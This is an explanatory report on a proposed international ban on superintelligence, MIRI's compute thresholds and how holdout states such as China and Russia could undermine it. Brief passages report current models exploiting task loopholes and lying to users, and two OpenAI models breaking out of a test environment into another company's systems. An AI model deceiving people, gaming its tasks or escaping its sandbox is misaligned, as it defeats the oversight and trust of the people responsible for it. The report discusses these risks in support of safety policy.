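# Russia, India, South Korea, Japan and Israel as possible holdouts from a halt on superintelligence

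## What a halt would ban, and how a state outside could undo it

A halt on superintelligence is a proposed international ban on development towards artificial intelligence that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its supporters include AI researchers, campaigners and some politicians. Most of their plans start with an agreement between the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest systems. A holdout is a state that refuses to join the agreement, leaves it or secretly breaks it. The coalition is the group of states that join and enforce it.

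An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Compute is the computing power available for training or running models. It comes mostly from specialised chips, and analysts measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download and run it. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, prefers that term to "open source" because having the weights does not give someone the means to repeat the training. Sovereign AI is a state's effort to have models and computing power that no foreign government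 or company can withdraw.

### Why some researchers want a halt

The most detailed case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty and the reasoning behind it. Scher and colleagues start from the fact that developers train AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. Training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and nobody can tell from them why a model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. People can survive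 such failures while the systems are weak, but they would have no chance to correct a mistake in a system able to outmanoeuvre them at everything. AI that automates AI research might take the field from human-level AI to systems far beyond it in months or a few years. Scher and colleagues therefore want development to stop before anyone builds AI that can do that research.

Researchers disagree about how likely a disaster is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if someone develops AI that outperforms people at all tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to extinction. Scher and colleagues base their policy on the 10% figure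 because regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on far smaller risks.

Even so, a halt might not have to last for decades. If early human-level systems could do alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that these systems might themselves be misaligned, and that nobody should stake so much on them. That shows relying on them would be risky, but it does not establish how long a halt must last. Scher and colleagues also allow that even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

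### Slowing down and stopping

Support for slowing or stopping the development of superintelligence has grown quickly. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, released an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, names Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the public figures who called for a prohibition that autumn.

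Employees of the AI companies made a more cautious request on July 28, 2026. In a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Shortly before the statement appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Experts told Nolan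 that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. The day after the statement appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A slowdown is a weaker measure than a halt. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposed in July 2026 to spread development over perhaps a decade, after which superintelligence would still arrive, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A halt would delay it until governments judged it safe. Both measures face an obstacle that Anthropic described in a June 2026 report, which Goldstein (2026) discusses in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would all have to stop under the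 same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had. Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

### What a halt would ban and what it would allow

Under MIRI's draft, governments would ban training runs above a training cap, which Scher and colleagues set at 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also move every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can monitor. (The H100, an Nvidia chip, is a common unit of AI computing power, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.) They would outlaw research on methods that make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading training over scattered machines, and on more efficient AI chips.

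Scher and colleagues regret the research ban but think a halt would fail without it. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer would need 1/27 of the original compute after three years and 1/243 after five. A cap that was strict at the start would let dangerous systems through, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations about sevenfold on its own.

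Under a halt, people could still use existing models, and companies could build narrow systems for medical diagnosis, driving or industrial automation. Small training runs would need no permission. Miotti draws a similar line in the Future of Life Institute Podcast. He would allow AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, because it does nothing outside its own field, but would ban AI that improves other AIs or can break out of its computing environment. Miotti expects AI to automate most labour even without superintelligence, so such a halt would hardly freeze the economy.

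### Two phased plans centred on Washington and Beijing

The older of the two plans is ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues (2024), which has three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and create institutions that prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti describes the 20 years as a forcing function, because it obliges planners to check whether their measures would last that long. Phase 1 adds international bodies to keep rivalry between states or a rogue developer from undermining the national rules. One would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Another would be a joint laboratory that shares the benefits of its proven-safe research with member countries, which gives hesitant governments a reason to join. In Phase 2, scientists work out how to predict what an AI system can do before anyone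 builds it, and use that knowledge to develop powerful AI under human control.

MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes a route that starts smaller. The United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each begins to track its own chips. They then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Next, they negotiate limits and test verification together, which leads to a binding agreement. An Executive Council, at first made up of only these two countries, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent. Other countries join after that, and the international community then turns to persuading the holdouts. Much of the world would therefore remain outside the halt for some time after the two leaders had stopped.

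Scher and colleagues focus on the United States and China because most frontier development takes place there and because the two together could draw in nearly every other state. Miotti argues that if countries do not agree to prevent superintelligence, one of them will have to force the rest, and forcing a nuclear power risks nuclear war. Asked how Washington and Beijing could agree, Miotti pointed to the bans on biological weapons and human cloning. Goldstein thinks China, which is set on erasing the American lead in compute, is unlikely to take part. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Eva B introduced a plan for middle powers to bind themselves by treaty first, without waiting for either superpower. That might build pressure for a halt, but the companies at the frontier would carry on until Washington and Beijing joined.

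### How a holdout could undo a halt

Even if the two powers agree to a halt, a state outside the agreement could undo it by building the banned system, by supplying or sheltering others who build it, or by giving other states a reason to refuse. MIRI lists these dangers in detail in a post about states that stay out of its proposed agreement.

The most obvious danger is that a holdout's national project succeeds. A government that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may race to build it. Other states would probably try sabotage, but those with their own chips might abandon the agreement and start racing too if they doubted that sabotage would work. So a holdout could end a halt just by looking close to success. It could also work more slowly, improving algorithms and hardware until a smaller cluster is enough. MIRI expects this to take a country with little compute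 many years. That seems right, because the threefold yearly gain came from researchers around the world with plenty of chips to experiment on, and one isolated country would struggle to match it.

A holdout with no superintelligence project of its own can still be useful to people who have one. A coalition member might secretly move banned research to a country without inspectors, and even the suspicion of this would damage trust among the other members. Researchers might also move there themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so a few emigrants could make a large difference to a small programme. Governments that feared losing them would have another reason to hesitate to join. A holdout's laboratory might also produce a model more capable than any available inside the coalition. If it released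 the weights, copies could reach every member state, and a cap on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control how people run models, which Miotti thinks would require far more surveillance than preventing the models from spreading.

A holdout can weaken a halt without doing any dangerous research. Coalition members must monitor every country outside, and the expense falls hardest on small states with modest intelligence services, some of which may stay out for that reason. Firms in a holdout have no compliance costs, so they can undercut firms in member states, and the firms that lose business will lobby their own governments against joining. Firms in countries outside the coalition also have a motive to lobby, since they would keep the profits from working close to superintelligence but would not have to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. MIRI warns that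 reluctance to join could spread between countries. It could even prevent a treaty from being formed, because a government that fears extinction may still refuse to stop if it expects a less careful country to overtake it.

MIRI attaches no probabilities to these dangers, which would take very different resources to bring about. A country can shelter a handful of researchers by giving them visas and a budget, but to build a superintelligence it would need chips, engineers and money on a scale few governments can reach.

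### MIRI's "couple of years"

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China made a deal without global enforcement, they write, the next closest actor would undo it, "likely in a couple of years". If that second estimate is right, the two powers gain little by stopping unless they can restrain third countries almost at once. If outsiders would need ten years, the two could stop first and bring in the rest at the pace of ordinary diplomacy.

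The support for the claim is thin. The claim takes up part of one sentence, names no country, and rests on an October 2025 version of a page on AI trends by country from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Such a comparison can show how far a country's best model trails the leaders while they are still advancing, but it is a poor guide to what would happen after they stop. A follower today can rent American chips, build on published Chinese weights and train on the outputs of stronger models. A short lag may owe more to that help, which a coalition would try to cut off, than to domestic ability. After matching the frontier, the follower would also have to go beyond it with no stronger model to copy. Scher and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how far the current frontier is from superintelligence. On the other hand, the frontier would be easier to reach once it stopped moving,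 and weights already in circulation would remain available.

Eva B's plan assumes that middle powers lack the means to compete seriously in the race. That is compatible with MIRI's estimate only if middle powers get their chance because the leaders stop.

Russia, India, South Korea, Japan and Israel are a good test of whether a state outside a halt could undo it. Each is a second-tier AI state, with a serious national effort to train large models but not one of the two leaders, and each has a different handicap. Russia is under sanctions, India depends on imported chips, and Japan relies on an industrial consortium. South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Israel has strong researchers but rents its computing power. A coalition would also have very different leverage over them. South Korea and Japan are American allies, while Russia is an adversary with a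 large nuclear arsenal. Other states could also hold out, but if none of these five could reach and pass the frontier within a few years, MIRI's next closest actor is hard to identify.

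## How much computing a holdout needs, and how much China has

A state outside a halt would need little computing to break the training cap and a great deal to match the best existing models. Discussions of holdouts often confuse these two bars, although the largest known training run used about 500 times as many operations as MIRI's proposed cap allows. The same formula gives the size of both:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

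Peak FLOP per second is the speed listed on a chip's specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, notes that these delays grow when a run spreads over tens of thousands of chips.

### Breaking the cap

A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster performs 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and reaches the cap in 2.5 million seconds.

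Developers can roughly double a chip's speed by using less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, and Epoch divides other chips' 8-bit speeds by this number to express them in H100-equivalents. MIRI calculates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the cap. That fits 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, and on the same assumptions 1,000 H100s would need 12 days.

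MIRI estimates that a run of this size costs about a million dollars. Buying the 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, which any state with a serious AI programme can afford.

MIRI calls the cap its Strict Threshold and adds a Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP. A developer planning a run between the two would have to declare it, get approval in advance and accept monitors who could pause it. MIRI would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. The same limit would apply to further post-training of models built before the agreement, even those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

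Governments would ideally limit what AI systems can do, but they can only test that after training, when it may be too late. They can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, so the agreement limits that instead. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, so MIRI set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below what the most advanced models use. It describes the cap as a gamble that this is not enough to train one with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. The Monitored Threshold is a further gamble that secret research will not make 10²² FLOP enough.

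A state that breaks the cap has used up a safety margin, but it may still be far from superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. When MIRI explained its thresholds, it did not consider even the stronger frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense. A small violation is serious because it is hard to detect. MIRI says inspectors would notice 100,000 chips and a 10²⁶ FLOP run much more easily than 1,000 chips and a 10²⁴ FLOP run, and it doubts that anyone can reliably detect a cluster of 16 chips.

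### Matching the frontier

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To repeat that run in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 H100s at the speed and utilisation in the example above. Renting them for that time would cost around $500 million at the rate implied by MIRI's estimate, and buying them would cost about $4.5 billion, not including buildings or power.

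Newer runs are probably larger. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and occupy 1.4 million H100s for 100 days. This is an extrapolation because companies publish too little to estimate most of the recent runs with confidence.

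The largest data centres are now big enough for such runs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that in November 2026 the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle had overtaken SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at an estimated 946 megawatts. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

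Power is only a rough guide to computing, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI still ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity, and Epoch's comparison with a Chinese site implies that Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the whole site were used for one training run at 40% utilisation, it would pass MIRI's cap in about 35 minutes and could repeat Grok 4's training in under two weeks. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 will have 1.8 million H100-equivalents at its planned full size and will have cost $58 billion.

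The computing a state needs to match the frontier is growing quickly, though a halt would stop this growth. In August 2024 the largest data center had 80,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count, and the record has since doubled every seven months. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center of December 2025 could have trained GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, more than 20 times a month. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if the trend of 2025 continued.

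Operations alone do not produce a frontier model, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's total, but labels the figure speculative. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements of its rivals, which use a lot of computing for experiments to find the best training recipe. Unless it could copy the recipe, a holdout would need computing for such experiments as well as for the final run.

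A determined government with few chips could compensate by taking chips from its cloud companies and universities and giving them to a single project. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside frontier laboratories. A country's total number of chips is therefore a better upper limit on its largest training run than the size of its best laboratory, provided the government can bring the chips together.

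### How better algorithms lower both bars

As algorithms improve, a holdout can match an existing frontier model with a smaller cluster, and a training run that stays under the cap produces a more capable model. MIRI expects an agreement to take effect one to two years after its proposal, and by then a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model than it did when MIRI chose that cap.

The threefold yearly gain that MIRI used to justify a research ban comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only gains from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In December 2025 MIRI published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which gives a much higher estimate based on models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training.

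MIRI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, falls 57-fold each year, which it rounds to 60. At that rate, the compute needed halves every two months. MIRI used Epoch's estimates of training compute and divided the index into five-point steps. For each step, it found the first model to reach the score and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. It drew a line through these record-setting models to measure how quickly the minimum compute fell, then averaged the slopes, giving more weight to steps with many record-setters. The median slope gives a 16-fold fall each year.

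The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It used about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have been legal under MIRI's cap.

The 60-fold figure is uncertain. The slopes for different scores range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year, and a few models with unusually high or low compute can change them a lot. One commenter on LessWrong argued that two high-compute models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produced most of the effect. MIRI's author reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The figure is still in doubt because developers of recent models may have tuned them to the benchmarks, and because many recent models reason at length before answering, which moves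 some of the computing from training to use. Even so, the commenter agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for developers who are catching up.

MIRI expects the computing needed to fall about 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Other estimates are lower. Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in 2025 and found a median of about tenfold, but put it in an appendix because they thought the method unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold each year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold gain to algorithms. Their result is about running models rather than training them, so it does not contradict MIRI's estimate, but it is a reason to doubt the top of MIRI's range.

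The choice of rate greatly affects how long a cap would keep Grok 4's level of capability out of reach. The table shows how long each rate would take to reduce a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall 500-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 5.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (appendix) | 10× | 2.7 years |
| MIRI, median slope | 16× | 2.2 years |
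| MIRI, best guess | 20× | 2.1 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.5 years |

MIRI's best guess is that after about two years, a holdout with 1,000 H100s could train a model as good as Grok 4 in a month. But this assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, which a halt is meant to prevent.

The most important distinction here is between catching up to the frontier and advancing it. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best model a given amount of compute can produce. Frontier progress is harder to measure, because researchers would need to know what an older method could have achieved with far more chips. Catching up may be faster because a follower knows the result is possible, often knows something about how the leader achieved it, and can use distillation,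 which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Another LessWrong commenter drew a reassuring conclusion from this. If developers make cheap models by distilling expensive ones, someone must build the expensive model first, so the cheap copies don't show that a small cluster could have produced the original. On that view, a holdout would slow down sharply once it matched the best models that existed when the halt began.

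That would help a halt only if the most advanced existing AI systems were not yet close to dangerous. In late 2025, MIRI thought it plausible that AI systems could do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years. If a halt came after they could, a holdout that only caught up to the frontier would have a system able to help it go further. An earlier halt would leave holdouts with less to copy.

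### How much computing China has

China is the obvious country to compare other holdouts with. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, as of October 2026 the United States had 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022, and China had about 10%, including chips it made itself. All other countries together had about 18%. Some of that belongs to American companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

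Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing depend on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% when measured by electrical power. Electrical power is a less useful measure of what China can train, because Chinese chips do less computing with the same electricity.

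Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It added up chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains, then estimated how many cases had escaped detection. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The two estimates overlap, but both are very uncertain. Epoch thinks investigators may have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of the diverted chips. Trade statistics add some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

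In most cases, Chinese companies can also legally rent American chips in data centres outside China. Nobody has a good figure for how many they use. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about nine million H100-equivalents were available to rent worldwide at the end of 2025, several times China's own stock. A coalition could end this access without entering China, so it adds little to what China could do as a holdout.

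Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with China's own chips, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, drawing 170 megawatts and costing $6.4 billion. It is about as large as the world's largest site was two years earlier. Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but needs about 18% as much power. Each H100-equivalent cost about $79,000, compared with roughly $32,000 at Colossus 2 when complete.

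Still, a site of this size is enough for a serious attempt. At 40% utilisation, Horinger would pass MIRI's cap in less than nine hours and take about six months to match the number of operations used to train Grok 4. Huawei's less mature software would probably make it slower in practice. Epoch expects the site to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

### China's supply of chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will have as much computing power as about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

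The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make most of it, and export controls restrict sales to China. In 2025 Huawei relied partly on a stockpile of Samsung memory, which Epoch expects it to exhaust in 2026. Half of its 2026 chips will use slower memory, and only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. It would then have few chips for foreign customers such as Russia.

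Chinese memory production should grow quickly, and processors will then become the bottleneck. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that many of SMIC's large AI chips are defective. Huawei is trying to compensate by putting more silicon in each package and more chips in each system. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

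China could close part of the gap by importing chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s, a more advanced Nvidia chip, would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Conflicting rules have kept most H200s out. Chinese customers may use the H200s they order only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Officials want domestic suppliers to meet as much as 80% of demand. This policy leaves Chinese developers with less computing power now, but it would make China less vulnerable if a coalition cut off its imports.

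Developers have begun to follow the policy. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). On paper, these would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly the computing power at Horinger. The delivery firm Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is accurate, China can already train large models without foreign chips, though not at the scale of the leading American developers.

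### China's models and researchers

China's best models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the models lagged by about six months. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's AI Index 2026, gives a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. A narrow gap on benchmarks can hide larger differences in harder work, and the comparison covers only released models.

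Chinese developers have achieved this with modest training runs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI estimates that Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These figures fit the evidence that catching up takes little computing, but they do not show that China could have reached the frontier first with the same number of chips. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would have to find the next improvements themselves.

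DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Meituan have each trained large models, so China has several competing teams with the necessary skills. The weights they publish also spread their methods to researchers abroad. Money is scarcer than skill. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese project on the scale of Colossus 2 would probably need state support.

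## How Russia trains models under sanctions

Russia probably has less than 1% of China's computing power, and the companies that made most of its AI chips no longer sell to it. Its AI programme depends mainly on Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which develops the GigaChat models, and Yandex, which competes with Google in Russian web search and develops YandexGPT. The finance ministry owns half of Sberbank, according to Gateway House's *The Kremlin*, so the state is directly involved in GigaChat.

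### How many chips Russia has

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Yandex and Sberbank equipped their supercomputers entirely with off-the-shelf foreign hardware, including Nvidia and Intel processors and network equipment, according to T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025). The United States and the European Union then restricted semiconductor sales to Russia, and Nvidia stopped supplying the country almost at once.

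Sberbank has since found other sources. *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) cites an anonymous person close to the bank's AI team, who said it had gathered about 9,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for AI) since February 2022. Dobrynin's employer, RFE/RL, could not confirm the number. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024 alone. Chinese and Indian companies are wary of selling to Russia because they could face sanctions themselves. That leaves Russian buyers with grey imports through countries such as Kazakhstan, and they cannot get chips quickly or in large quantities this way. Nvidia does not honour the warranty on these chips, so when one burns out, the owner has to find another.

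The best figure for the whole country dates from March 2025, when Russian data centres had about 10,000 GPUs, according to www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025). An executive at the telecom company Rostelecom said the country would need 70,000 by 2030. The 10,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that Sberbank has about 9,000, because that would have left about 1,000 for Yandex and everyone else in Russia. Either Sberbank has fewer than 9,000 or the national count leaves some chips out. Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters cannot show which is true, because Epoch AI estimates that the database covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025.

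Converting the count into H100-equivalents requires guessing which chips they are. The most popular AI chips in Russia are the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, which is a little under a third as fast, so the 10,000 GPUs were equivalent to between about 3,200 and 10,000 H100s. If Russia has since kept to the pace needed to reach 70,000 GPUs by 2030, it now has about 20,000. If half of those are H100s and half are A100s, they are equivalent to about 13,000 H100s.

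Spending figures allow for a higher number of chips. *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports a forecast by the head of MWS AI, a Russian AI company, that businesses and government bodies would spend 170 billion roubles on AI in 2025, 70% of it on hardware. That is about $1.3 billion for hardware, enough for 42,000 H100s at the normal price. The real number must be lower, because the hardware budget also covers servers and networks, and middlemen charge more than Nvidia does. The table shows what each estimate would mean if Russia put every chip into one training run at 40% utilisation.

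| Assumption | H100-equivalents | Time to reach MIRI's cap | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 10,000 A100s and no growth since March 2025 | 3,200 | 9 days | 12 years |
| Middle: equal numbers of A100s and H100s, doubled since March 2025 | 13,000 | 2 days | 3 years |
| High: 10,000 H100s, plus 42,000 bought in 2025 | 52,000 | 13 hours | 9 months |

The estimates of Russia's computing power differ sixteenfold, and even the high one is less than 3% of China's. At the low estimate, Russia's chips together could still exceed the training cap in little more than a week. No Russian company could come close to that speed alone, because the chips belong to several owners and sit in different buildings.

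Russia has announced far more computing power than it has installed. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. Together, all ten would be about large enough to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days. In March 2025, however, the whole country had roughly as many GPUs as one of these machines would need. In November 2026, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* still described a "microchip hunger" among Russian companies.

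Electricity is a smaller problem. The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, drew 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that rate, 20,000 GPUs need about 30 megawatts, and Russian data centres had connections for about 2,600 megawatts in April 2024. Building sites are harder to find. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, Russian banks complained in November 2024 that finding land for a 60-megawatt data centre around Moscow or St Petersburg could take three years. But a single data centre of that size could run 40,000 chips, which is probably more than Russia has.

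### The queue for Huawei's chips

In May 2026, during President Vladimir Putin's visit to Beijing, Sberbank's chief executive German Gref said on state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese processors, but he did not say which ones. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* names Huawei's Ascend 950 family as the most likely. Sberbank would need both versions of the chip. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly to run finished models and the 950DT to train new ones. The 950DT was not due until the last quarter of 2026.

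Sberbank would join a long queue for Huawei's 950PR processors. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of them in 2026. ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth, and Alibaba and Tencent were also waiting. Huawei cannot quickly make more, because its manufacturer needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished processor. Chinese chipmakers charged up to 50% more for new AI chips in September 2026 than two months earlier, mainly because memory had become more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

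Chinese demand for Huawei's chips may grow further. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that a new ban on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips would hurt China's AI industry at first but speed up work on domestic alternatives. Companies that can no longer rent chips abroad have more reason to compete for Huawei's.

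Huawei has begun to install the training chip, so far mostly in small clusters. In September, it opened a cluster in Shanghai with a branch of the state-owned China Telecom that has room for 1,024 chips. In November, a $150 million cluster for foreign customers began operating in the southern port of Shantou, where undersea cables come ashore. Customers send their data to China, where models process it and send back the answers. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would be far larger. ServerNews names no Russian buyer.

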